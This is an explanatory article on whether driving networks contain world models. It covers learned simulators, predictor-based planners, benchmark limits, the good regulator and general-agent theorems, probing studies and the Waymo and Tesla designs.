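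The British company Wayve has a similar series of models called GAIA. Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that generates video from several cameras at once, in British, American and German settings, with control over the car's own motion, other road users, the environment and road features. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International calls it an "offboard" tool, meaning it doesn't run in the car. GAIA-3 followed in December 2025 with 15 billion parameters, double the figure for GAIA-2, according to MarkLines' *Wayve, UK, launches GAIA-3, to evaluate and validate autonomous driving AI safely*. As the title suggests, Wayve built it mainly for testing. EVMagz reports that it was trained on about ten times as much data as GAIA-2 and can create dangerous "what-if" versions of a scene, change the visual conditions, and test the same driving AI on different vehicles.

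Simulators of this kind can show a car leaving the recorded route, which redrawn recordings can't. NVIDIA, which built one called OmniDreams, gives the example of turning right at a junction where the recorded car went straight.

However, engineers can control a simulated scene without knowing what would happen in it on a real road. If Waymo's engineers test whether the car could have gone first instead of giving way, the result depends on the other driver's response, which either they script or the model guesses. The recording can't show whether that response is realistic, because the car gave way. For the elephant, there may be no recording at all. Such tests can reveal foolish behavior in the driving software before it happens on a road, but they are much weaker evidence that the software is safe. Waymo's announcement offers demonstrations, with no measurements of how often simulated road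 users behave like real ones.

### Planners that consult a predictor while driving

Song and colleagues give a good example of why a car might benefit from its own predictor. A car on a motorway approaches a merge as another vehicle comes down the ramp. Keeping its speed and slowing down both look fine at first, but they leave different gaps a few seconds later.

Their planner starts with 32 candidate paths, each four seconds long, and a base score for each. For every candidate, the predictor starts from the current latent state and steps forward along the path. A further network compares the intended path with the predicted future and adjusts the score:

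new score = b + λσ(ρ)tanh(Δs)

Here b is the base score and Δs is the suggested correction. The tanh function keeps the correction between −1 and 1, and σ(ρ), which lies between 0 and 1, is its weight. The constant λ sets the largest possible change.

Suppose λ is 0.1, path A has a base score of 0.80 and path B has 0.75. If the predicted futures lower A by 0.04 and raise B by 0.04, the scores become 0.76 and 0.79, and the car takes path B. A path C with a base score of 0.50 can't be chosen, because its score can't rise above 0.60 and A's can't fall below 0.70. The predictor can therefore change the choice only between paths with close base scores, which also limits the damage when a prediction is wrong.

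*World4Drive* (2025) predicts a latent future for each of several driving intentions and follows the path with the highest score. It learns to score them by checking which predicted future came closest to what happened in the recording. A high score therefore means that the predicted future resembles the result of human driving, which is usually safe, but the score doesn't measure safety. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, describes how WorldRFT addresses safety more directly by training with rewards that account for collisions, and collides significantly less often than a version trained only by supervised learning.

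The predictor in *ActWorld-JEPA* has to compute 256 future states for a single decision, eight for each of 32 candidates. It reduces the computation needed by using a very compact state. *ManeuverFlow* (2026) describes another planner, WoTE, that also runs its predictor separately for every candidate. *ManeuverFlow* instead makes one shared forecast of the scene from above and looks up the part relevant to each path.

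*Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2026) goes further by dropping step-by-step prediction in the car. During training, its network learns to store information about the future in a shared memory, which it can then query directly for each candidate path. This cuts computation by a factor of roughly the number of candidates times the number of steps, or about 256 in a planner the size of *ActWorld-JEPA*. The paper argues that a planner only needs enough information to rank the paths. That may be right, but a shared memory seems less suited to the merge, where the future depends on which path the car takes.

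### What the benchmark scores measure

*ActWorld-JEPA* scored 94.1 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a widely used planning benchmark, compared with 83.4 for UniAD. But Song and colleagues had adjusted the final selection step using overall results from the test scenes, so that score is probably somewhat inflated. On the benchmark's second version, the planner scored 91.6 on the ordinary scenes and 42.7 on a harder set.

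NAVSIM calculates what would happen if the car followed the proposed path, but the surrounding traffic doesn't respond, so it isn't a full closed-loop test. A planner that correctly predicts that the merging driver will brake gets no credit, because that driver never brakes in NAVSIM. The benchmark therefore leaves out the interaction that Song and colleagues use to justify their design. The rollout-free planner's developers also report leading results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator test, which is more relevant evidence.

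A high score doesn't show that the predictor caused it, either. *ActWorld-JEPA* and UniAD differ in their encoders, candidate paths and training as well as in their use of prediction. The correction network also receives the current scene along with the predicted future, so it could improve the ranking while making little use of the forecast. To measure the predictor's contribution, researchers have to remove it and keep everything else the same. Dauner and colleagues did this with their hand-written planner, which gained six points in reactive traffic from a very simple forecast. A learned predictor should be judged by how much it adds beyond the gain from a simple forecast.

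### False but plausible futures

A predictor learns from recordings that contain almost no crashes, so it has hardly any examples of what happens when a car steers towards a parked lorry. It may generate a smooth, realistic future in which the car misses the lorry, because nearly all of its examples end without a crash. *ReSim* (2025) notes that developers can't collect a wide range of dangerous manoeuvres in the real world. It adds bad driving from a conventional simulator to the training data, so that the model also learns from actions with bad outcomes.

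*ActWorld-JEPA* has a related weakness. Its planner has to compare 32 paths, but in training Song and colleagues can check the predicted future only for the path the recorded car took, since nobody knows what would have followed from the other 31.

Choosing the path with the highest predicted score makes the problem worse because it favors paths the predictor has overrated. Suppose 32 paths are equally good and the predictor's scores for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest score will be about 2 points too high, even though the predictor has no overall bias towards optimism. Similar paths tend to have similar errors, so the effect should be smaller in a real planner. But if one path is dangerous and the predictor misses the danger, that path is the most likely to be chosen because of an error. A planner that searches more paths has more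 chances to encounter such a mistake.

Long forecasts add another problem because each step starts from the previous prediction. *Autonomy*, an earlier comma.ai article, explains that the company's simulator had been trained only to predict one step ahead from real data. In a long simulation it had to continue from its own output, which could differ from anything in its training, and the simulation could diverge. Driving models trained by imitation have the same problem, known as compounding error. comma.ai now varies the noise level during the simulator's training to make it less sensitive to errors in its own output.

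The consequences of a prediction error depend on where the predictor runs. An error in a training simulation can make a policy learn the wrong behaviour, but developers may catch the problem in tests before release. If an onboard predictor makes the same error, the car may act on it within a fraction of a second. A validation layer can catch some of these errors by checking the chosen path against a separate list of tracked objects. This check won't help if the predictor and the validation layer rely on the same detector and that detector missed a lorry.

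## Whether good driving requires a world model, and how to test for one

Engineers built all the predictors described so far on purpose. A driving network might also develop one that nobody designed, simply because training made it drive well. There is an argument that this has to happen:

1. Driving well means getting good outcomes despite disturbances such as traffic, bends and bad weather.
2. Anything that does this well must contain a model of what it controls.
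3. A network that has learned to drive well therefore contains a model of the road and its traffic.
4. The network uses that model to choose its actions, so it should keep driving well when conditions change.

Few people would dispute the description of good driving. Several people have tried to prove mathematically the link between control and modelling. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network uses a model it contains.

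### The good regulator theorem

The best-known proof comes from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They consider a regulator that responds to a system in state s with an action r. The state and the action together produce an outcome, z = ψ(r, s). Regulation succeeds, by their definition, when the outcomes are as predictable as possible, which they measure by entropy:

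H = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes, and p(z) is the probability of each.

Suppose a car in one particular situation sometimes brakes and sometimes steers, with different outcomes. Choosing the response with the more common outcome every time would make the outcomes more predictable, so this car wasn't the best possible regulator. If braking and steering lead to the same outcome, the car can drop one of them at no cost. The simplest of the best regulators therefore responds to each state in only one way:

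r = h(s)

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions follow from the system's states. They add that other regulators may do equally well without being models, but that these are needlessly complex.

This is much less than the title suggests. If a car's sensors reveal everything, the formula has the same form as a reactive policy, a = π(o). A rule that assigns a brake pressure to every combination of gap and speed would qualify as a model, even though it stores no history and makes no predictions.

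Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the best regulator only has to behave like one that works out the system's state and then acts on it. The proof doesn't show that it works out the state internally. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the state perfectly, which no car does.

Entropy is also an odd measure of good driving. If a car completes 99% of its trips and crashes on 1%, its outcomes have an entropy of about 0.08 bits. A car that never moves and a car that crashes on every trip both have an entropy of zero, which is the best possible score.

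Wentworth repairs the theorem by adding conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator must make the best possible decisions. It must receive some information early that it needs later, and store no more of that information than necessary. The decisions it could face later must also be varied enough that any difference in what it has learned could matter to at least one of them. Under these conditions, the stored information must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the state of the system.

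The cyclist who rides behind a van fits part of this description, because the car gets information about the cyclist early and needs it a second later. But training doesn't produce perfect decisions, and a driving network may store far more than it needs about some things and far less about others. The repaired theorem is a reason to expect systems that drive well to remember useful information, but it doesn't prove that any particular network does.

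*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the good regulator theorem for agents that observe only part of their surroundings. Whenever an agent keeps a situation within acceptable bounds, an observer can describe the agent as having beliefs about its environment that change consistently with what it senses. However, the observer supplies this description, and the beliefs may be trivial. The paper's example is a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so can be assigned only one belief, that the door is in one of the positions where the doorstop can hold it.

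A car that crawls past every parked van is a little like the doorstop. An observer could say it believes a cyclist may be hiding there, but that belief would never change, even if the car had just watched a cyclist ride behind one of the vans.

### A theorem about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use "world model" to mean an action-conditioned predictor. They prove the stronger result that anyone who can question a sufficiently capable agent about its choices can work out the probabilities for such a predictor from the answers.

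The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time. It also assumes that the agent observes the whole state. The agent must be able to pursue a wide range of goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals, and its chance of success on every goal must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

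The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose other drivers make room 30% of the time when a car edges into a gap. We ask the agent to choose between two goals for its next 20 attempts: that drivers make room at most k times, or that they make room more than k times. Its first action shows which goal it chose. If k is 5, "more than 5" is the better bet, with a 58% chance. If k is 6, "at most 6" is better, with a 61% chance. A perfect agent therefore switches goals when k reaches 6, and 6 out of 20 is 30%. We can infer how often drivers make room from the agent's choices, without examining its internals.

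For an imperfect agent, the estimate P̂ of a true probability P has a limited error:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the error is at most about 0.105. Reducing that limit tenfold requires goals about a hundred times as long. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the same agent's error could be as large as 0.0067, nearly seven times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent need not learn rare transitions, but those may be the ones that matter for a car in novel conditions.

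They also tested a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. If an agent is good only at goals that it must reach immediately after its first action, its choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing an agent that makes the best choices whatever the probabilities are, and so needs no world model in their sense.

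### Whether a car meets the conditions

In the formula, n counts sub-goals, not time steps. Driving to one destination is a single sub-goal, even though the car has to look more than one step ahead because stopping takes seconds and the software makes many decisions a second. With n = 1, the formula divides by zero and sets no limit on the error. For a route with four stops in order, the limit is still loose. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error could be as large as 0.43, so the estimate could be anything from 7% to 93%.

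Driving also fits other assumptions poorly. Snow changes the probability that a car will skid, so the probabilities aren't fixed. Some crashes leave a car unable to drive, so it can't always get from one state to another. The agent can't observe everything either, such as a cyclist hidden behind a van.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of their environment and agents that sometimes choose at random, provided δ is below one half. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that observe everything and never choose at random, the theorem needs only goals with two alternatives, so an agent must master far fewer goals.

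That sounds closer to driving, but the proof for hidden states has two strange features. Its goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could perform perfectly without knowing the underlying world. The proof also has no penalty for taking a long time, so the best strategy is to move mostly at random until the right events occur. Adding a time penalty, which passengers would want, might make the theorem false.

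Richens and colleagues also say their theorem shows only that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. So even a car that met every condition might not compare the results of braking and carrying on before it acts. We think the theorems make learned world models plausible in very flexible agents, but they don't settle whether a car with a narrow job has one, so someone has to test a driving network to find out what it contains.

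### Reading a network's activity and editing it

A probe is a small model that reads a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. Researchers run the network on many scenes, record its activity as a list of numbers, h, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

estimate = w·h + b

comes as close as possible to the known value in each scene. They then check the probe on scenes it has not been fitted to.

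Suppose a probe estimates the distance between the car's path and a cyclist hidden behind a van. With h = (2, 1), w = (3, −1) and b = 4, the estimate is 6 − 1 + 4 = 9 metres. If such estimates are accurate while the cyclist is hidden, the network's activity contains a record of the cyclist.

However, the probe itself may be computing part of the answer. If the answer is obvious from the input, a probe can succeed even when the network has computed nothing useful. Researchers can check for this by fitting a second probe to the raw input or to an untrained network. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes another check, which tests whether the probe can learn arbitrary labels just as well.

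Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers change the network's activity and check whether the car drives differently. In the example, changing h to (0.8, 1.4) moves the probe's estimate from 9 metres to 5. If the car now brakes earlier, the information affects its driving. If nothing changes, the network may hold the information without using it, or may use it in a form that the edit missed.

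Studies of robots show why both kinds of test are necessary. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) examined networks that turn images and instructions into movements. Probes recovered the link between instruction and scene with over 99% accuracy, so the study traced the remaining problem to the later part of the network that produces actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), by contrast, found that words about direction strongly affected one robot network's actions but hardly changed the overall pattern of its activity, so comparing activity alone would have missed the effect.

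Behavioural tests need no access to the network's activity. Testers can alter a scene, as Bansal and colleagues did when they removed a stop sign. They can also show the software two recordings that end with the same images, only one of which earlier shows a cyclist riding behind a van. A reactive policy must respond identically to both endings. Behavioural tests can also mislead, as they did with a network that gave taxi directions.

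### The taxi network

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained neural networks on routes through Manhattan. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns, such as north then east, but no map. The real map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One neural network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and a third from random wandering.

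All three networks seemed to have learned the map. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and probes could usually identify the current intersection. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

Vafa and colleagues then used a stricter test, compression. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any legal continuation of one is also legal for the other. A network with a coherent map should therefore accept the same continuations for both. The researchers also forced the networks off course by sometimes replacing a network's turn with a different legal one picked at random.

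| Training routes | Probe accuracy | Compression score (perfect = 1) | Valid routes without detours | With a 10% chance of a detour at each turn | With a 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues drew a street map from the routes generated by the network trained on random wandering. The map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They also added errors to routes from the true map at the same rate as the network made them, and the map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the real street map.

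Later work has superseded this result, which people have often cited as evidence that networks don't learn world models. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) retrained networks on the same task and found that adding layers greatly improved the results. It also changed the test so that trips required no longer planning than those in training, because a planning failure could otherwise be mistaken for a faulty map.

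Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the original network trained on random wandering. This activity distinguished almost every intersection. To test whether the network used this information, they changed its internal record of its position to a different intersection next to the destination. In 200 sampled cases, the network then chose the correct turn from the new position 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and random edits of the same kind produced that turn only 8% of the time. The network also encoded the direction of the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed this information, the network's turns remained legal, but it had great trouble reaching distant destinations.

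So this network had a good map and used it, but it made errors because it lost track of its position. It stored thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, and on long, unfamiliar trips the signal for the current intersection grew weak enough for a wrong one to replace it. The test trips typically started 32 moves from their destination, compared with 9 in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move, the success rate in their hardest detour test rose from 63% to 72%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

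Their results for the other two networks fit the original conclusion much better. Even in the larger of these, trained on routes with altered street lengths, the researchers could identify only 17% of intersections at least 90% of the time, compared with 99.6% in the network trained on random wandering. (The earlier probe scores were higher partly because they averaged over trips, which pass through busy intersections more often.) The training routes seem to have mattered most. A network that only follows efficient routes has little need to learn the streets it never takes, which is much the same problem as learning to drive only from good drivers.

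Beckmann and colleagues describe a 2025 follow-up by Vafa and colleagues in which networks had trouble applying what they had learned to new tasks with the same underlying structure, and tended to group together situations that allow the same next moves. A driving network that did this might store a pole and a waiting pedestrian in much the same way, since it should steer around both. The difference would matter only when the pedestrian started to walk. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network but view it more favorably, because confusing two intersections with the same legal turns does no immediate harm.

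The taxi study changes what we can conclude from a failure on the road. A car that behaves badly in an unfamiliar place may lack a world model, or it may have a good one but have lost track of where things are. Its behaviour could look the same in both cases. The taxi networks also had an easier job than a car, because Manhattan's street map was fixed and each turn always had the same result.

### What researchers have found in driving networks

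*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about driving. It examines a network trained to imitate human drivers, one trained by reinforcement learning, and SMART, an existing network that predicts the paths of many vehicles at once. All three learned from Waymo's public recordings and took vehicle positions as input instead of camera images. None of them runs in a production car.

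Jeon and colleagues fitted probes to predict where a nearby vehicle would be 1 to 4 seconds later, using a grid of squares 12.5 metres wide. The probes did better on the networks' activity than on the raw input, so the networks had computed something about the future. Most of the improvement came from easy cases such as vehicles going straight, and predictions for turning vehicles improved much less. With more training data, the imitation and reinforcement networks got better at ignoring distant vehicles, but they still didn't clearly separate nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away.

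The reinforcement network received only the current moment as input, but its activity still contained a simple traffic forecast. The imitation network received five moments, or about half a second. Neither network could have retained any information about a cyclist who had been hidden for a full second.

In scenes that ended in a collision, the probe's signal for the other vehicle became strong only in the last second. That is too late for most purposes, since the car in the cyclist example had to start braking by the beginning of that second. But the analysis covered only crashes, and a network that had detected the danger earlier might have avoided the crash and been left out of the sample. The analysis therefore shows what went wrong in these crashes, but provides much less evidence about how early the networks usually detect other vehicles.

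When Jeon and colleagues removed all the other vehicles, the networks left the road more often and made less progress, although driving alone should have been easier. They suggest that the networks had come to depend on other vehicles as a cue, perhaps because nearly all the training recordings contained some. More training data reduced the problem.

They also edited the networks' predictions. In some scenes they moved another vehicle's predicted position into the car's path, and in others they corrected a wrong prediction. They read the car's own plan with a second probe, and it changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation network, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement network and 40 of 64 for SMART. Correcting a prediction often improved the plan, but there were only 34 such cases across the three networks.

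This is good evidence that predictions about other vehicles can influence a network's plan. It is weaker evidence about driving, because the researchers measured the plan a probe decoded, not how the car moved. The plan didn't change in nearly four out of ten cases. Some plans also stayed close to the right path even though the prediction was wrong, so a network may sometimes drive well without an accurate prediction.

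Other researchers are probing networks that start from camera images. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) places probes throughout networks that combine images with language, because information can disappear between stages. It cites an earlier comparison in which two ways of connecting the image part to the language part both lost fine spatial detail. *Structured Representation Probing* checks a network's activity related to road users, the map and the car itself for signs that a serious failure is coming, so that the car could give a warning. Such a warning could be useful even if nobody knew whether the network contained a world model.

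### Testing a car from outside

Most outsiders can't probe or edit the network in a production car, although openpilot's networks are public. Outsiders can still test a car's memory on a closed track by having a dummy cyclist ride behind a parked van on some runs and leaving the cyclist out on others.

If the car slows equally on all runs, it may just be cautious around vans. If it slows more when a cyclist has disappeared, it has kept some information from earlier. Euro NCAP's hidden-cyclist test can't distinguish between these cases if the cyclist is out of sight from the start.

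Varying the time out of sight would show how long the software keeps the information. Autoware's tracker, with its default settings, should lose the cyclist after one second, and openpilot's driving network after about two. Varying the cyclist's speed would help distinguish a forecast from a simple timer. A cyclist who needs two seconds to pass the van at 5 metres per second needs four seconds at half that speed. Software that predicts the cyclist's movement can brake later or more gently for the slower cyclist, whereas a rule to slow down for three seconds after losing sight of any cyclist would treat both alike.

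A tester would need many runs, because cars don't respond exactly the same way each time. The tester would have more trouble finding out whether the software compares forecasts for different actions, because a forecast of the cyclist's path combined with a written rule could produce the same braking.

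## What Waymo and Tesla have disclosed

Nobody outside Waymo or Tesla can examine the networks in their cars, so most of what outsiders know about the two designs comes from the companies' own employees. For Waymo, the main sources are co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov, vice president of onboard software Srikanth Thirumalai, and Dragomir Anguelov. For Tesla, they are chief executive Elon Musk and Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI team. All five have a commercial reason to make their own company's design sound safer or more advanced than a rival's. They are most credible when they give specifics or admit a weakness.

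### From EMMA to the Waymo Foundation Model

In 2024, Waymo researchers published EMMA, a single network built on Google's general-purpose AI model Gemini. The journalist Timothy Lee describes it in *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, a December 2025 article in Understanding AI. EMMA turned camera images directly into a planned path, a list of objects and a sketch of the road layout. Its developers acknowledged that poor spatial reasoning and heavy computing demands were obstacles to real-world use. Dolgov told Lee that such a design makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

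Waymo kept the idea and added parts to make up for its weaknesses. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, also from December 2025, presents the Waymo Foundation Model, which has three main parts.

A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs a list of objects and their attributes, along with embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training. Dolgov told Lee that the encoder has to be fast and accurate because an object may appear from behind a parked car.

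A vision-language model, a network that handles images and text together, runs beside it. Waymo trained this model using Gemini and then on its own driving data. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on the road ahead. The lanes around the fire may be physically clear, but the model can supply a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route.

The world decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do, produce a detailed map and generate the car's path. During training, errors in the decoder's output also adjust the other two parts, so the system is an end-to-end network in the broad sense.

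Dolgov defends embeddings by arguing that engineers can't list every variable a good driver needs. Others defend joint training with a similar argument. Lee suspects that the encoder resembles MoST, a 2024 Waymo research system that learned an embedding for each object, but Waymo gave him few details.

Waymo says it still keeps the readable list of objects and road features because software in the car can check a path against it, the simulator can run efficiently from it, and it provides clear feedback for training and evaluation.

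### Does the decoder predict the effect of the car's actions?

Waymo calls the Foundation Model a "world model", but that term doesn't specify whether the car compares the results of different actions. In the conference slides *ML at Waymo*, Tsui (2026), the company's head of machine-learning platform, calls the decoder "generative" and lists driving actions and predictions for other road users among its outputs.

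A network that generates both together could support action-conditioned prediction. Suppose it generates 100 possible futures for a merge. In 40 of them the Waymo goes first, and in 30 of those 40 the other driver brakes. The software could then estimate a 75% chance that the other driver will brake if the Waymo goes first:

p(brakes | Waymo goes first) = 30 / 40 = 0.75

That figure may be too optimistic. In recordings, drivers often go first because the other driver has already started to make room. The 75% therefore partly reflects when drivers choose to go, and other drivers would make room less often for a car that pushed in at other times. Training in a closed-loop simulator can reduce this error if the simulated drivers respond realistically. Waymo has disclosed the two kinds of output, but not whether the car uses them this way.

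### The smaller network in the car

The networks that Waymo adapts from the Foundation Model are too big to run in a car. Waymo uses these large "teachers" to train smaller "students", a method known as distillation. In a common form of it, the student minimises

L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the teacher gives to option i and qᵢ is the student's. Suppose a recorded driver waited behind a parked lorry. The recording shows only that the driver waited, but a teacher that gives waiting 60% and passing 40% also conveys that passing was a reasonable choice. With natural logarithms, a student that gives the same odds has a loss of 0.67, and one that is 90% sure of waiting has a loss of 0.98.

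Waymo says the onboard network has the same structure as the Foundation Model and retains the teachers' performance, but gives no measurements. Because training averages the loss over many scenes, a student could match its teacher in ordinary traffic but retain less of what the teacher learned about burning vehicles.

A separate network, the Critic, looks for poor driving in Waymo's road data. Waymo then generates better alternatives and trains the driving network on them. This resembles DAgger, because the corrections apply to situations that the software itself got into. But the Critic and the driving network both come from the Foundation Model, so they may fail to recognise the same hazards, in which case the Critic won't flag the resulting mistakes.

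### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's December post also mentions a separate validation layer in the car that checks the paths the driving network generates. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (26 August 2026), Thirumalai called this layer "AI-based" but wrote that it checks every proposed path against hard physical limits and traffic laws. It uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI", and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

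These descriptions are compatible if engineers wrote the limits and networks supply the numbers checked against them. In Mobileye's formula for following distance, a car at 20 metres per second needed a gap of about 43 metres. A written rule compares the actual gap with 43 metres, but a network may have to measure that gap. The collision check also needs a forecast of where other road users will go. A rule about stopping for school buses is easy to write, but it works only if the software recognises the bus and its signals.

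Waymo may instead have trained a network to judge paths, using the limits as its training signal. The limits would then not be hard limits, because a trained network can approve a path it should have learned to reject. The phrase "hard backstop" suggests written limits, but the mention of reinforcement learning suggests a trained network. The layer could also contain both.

It is also unclear how independent the layer is. Thirumalai calls it independent, but according to the December post, the world decoder produces "signals for trajectory validation", so the layer seems to get some of its information from the network it checks. Suppose the driving network proposes a dangerous path in 1 of every 1,000 difficult situations, and the layer misses 1 dangerous path in 100. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, a dangerous path gets through once in 100,000 situations. But if half of the dangerous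 paths result from a missed object, and the layer relies on the same object list as the network, the layer approves all of that half, and a dangerous path gets through about once in 2,000 situations.

Waymo hasn't disclosed how often the layer rejects a path or what the car does when that happens.

### The case against pure end-to-end driving

In his post, Thirumalai objects to networks that take in raw pixels and output steering commands, because it is hard to find out how they reach a decision. He also said in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation.

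This testimony comes from a company that has tried the alternative and driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. But Thirumalai gave no failure rates for the systems Waymo rejected, so outsiders can't judge how far they fell short or whether more training would have fixed them. Axios also pointed out that Waymo would benefit if regulators adopted its recommended standards, since they favour a company with years of testing.

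Waymo's objection is narrow, since the company also argues for fewer, larger models and for letting data determine what is relevant instead of "brittle human priors". Elluswamy makes much the same case for Tesla. Waymo's software now takes its high-definition map as another input alongside the sensors, and the company describes the map as a kind of memory. Thirumalai acknowledges that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness, so Waymo's only provides hints to the rest of the system.

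Anguelov was more cautious in a March 2025 interview that Lee quotes. He said a few large components simplify development, but that the field had not agreed on whether there should be only one.

### Tesla's single network

Tesla said that version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which reached customers in 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code written by engineers with one network. But Futu News' *特斯拉大裁员后的豪赌!FSD v12价值几何?* reports that a little over 2,000 of the 300,000 lines of rules remained.

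The number of lines of code is a poor measure of how much the rules matter. A command to brake whenever the gap falls below a limit takes only a few lines and can override a network with billions of weights. Two thousand lines could contain many such limits or none.

The fullest public account of Tesla's system is *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a talk Elluswamy (2025) gave at a research workshop in October. He said that a single large network takes in camera video and other sensor data and produces the next action. The network no longer has a separate step for detecting vehicles and road edges, though it can learn to detect them implicitly.

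Elluswamy conceded that Tesla's earlier modular software was much easier to debug. He gave three reasons for abandoning it: human preferences are hard to write in code, the interface between perception and planning loses information, and a single network runs in a predictable time. To illustrate the first, he showed a car steering into the oncoming lane to avoid a deep puddle. A written cost function needs penalties for the puddle and the oncoming lane, and the oncoming-lane penalty must depend on how far ahead the car's cameras have a clear view. Engineers could write that, but they would have to keep adding terms as new cases came up.

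Another clip, which Elluswamy has used in at least three talks, is better evidence about prediction. A car ahead begins to spin, hits a barrier and bounces back towards the Tesla's lane. The Tesla brakes at about 4 metres per second squared before the other car reaches the barrier. Elluswamy takes this as a sign that the network predicts the rebound.

The network might be forecasting the rebound, or it might have learned from similar clips to brake when a car turns too sharply for a lane change, without forecasting where that car will end up. Replaying the spin in a simulator with the barrier removed could help distinguish the two. If the Tesla still braked just as hard, it would not be relying on a forecast of the rebound. Tesla chose the clip, and it has not said how often its cars fail to react in similar situations.

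### How much history the network receives

In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (February 2026), Elluswamy explained why the network needs a history of the scene. At a four-way stop, for instance, a driver has to remember who arrived first. In his example, 30 seconds of history is about 2 billion tokens (small units of input), from which the network produces two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration.

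A 30-second history would be far longer than the two seconds that openpilot's driving network receives. A cyclist hidden behind a van for three seconds would still appear in the earlier images. But when Elluswamy gave a talk of the same title in June, he described the figures as an illustration, not the exact configuration. Even a true 30-second history wouldn't guarantee that the network retained information about the cyclist, because it must discard nearly all of its input to reduce 2 billion tokens to two numbers.

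The inputs listed in the June talk also include maps and navigation, so Tesla's system takes some map data even though the company is known for driving without high-definition maps.

### Readable outputs that Tesla can switch off

Elluswamy says Tesla's network can output driving commands, objects, traffic lights, road boundaries, occupied space and plain-language explanations. The network can also reconstruct the scene in 3D using Gaussian splatting, a technique that represents surfaces as many soft, coloured blobs. When someone in the February audience asked for more examples, he mentioned vehicles' positions, shapes and predicted movements.

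These outputs resemble the readable parts of Waymo's system, but they seem to have a different role in the car. Elluswamy said Tesla can attach them during training and detach them when the car is driving, or use them only for debugging. In the first case, they serve as extra training tasks, like the prediction task in *Latent-WAM*.

By June, Elluswamy was describing the outputs as "reasoning traces" that help produce the right action. If the car drives around cones into a closed road, engineers can check whether the network recognised the closure. He said this is how Tesla can give guarantees about rare situations.

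That claim is too strong. An engineer can learn a lot from such a trace after a mistake, but the trace can't prevent one unless some part of the car's software acts on it. The trace also may not explain the car's action. UniAD sometimes planned a reasonable path around an object that its tracker had missed, and a network could also label a closed road correctly and still drive into it. To find out whether Tesla's network relies on the contents of the trace, researchers would have to edit the network's activity, as Jeon and colleagues did with much smaller driving networks.

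### Tesla's neural simulator

Tesla also has a learned simulator, which Elluswamy presented in all three talks. It receives past video and the car's controls, and generates the next images for all eight cameras. Tesla can train it on any recorded driving, good or bad. It uses the same kind of data as the driving network, but takes the action as an input and produces the scene, rather than the reverse.

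Engineers connect the two networks in a loop. They replay an old mistake, such as a car passing too close to a pedestrian, and check whether newer software gives the pedestrian more room. They can also alter a recorded scene so that a neighbouring vehicle cuts in. Elluswamy showed a continuous six-minute simulation in which a person steered through generated streets in real time.

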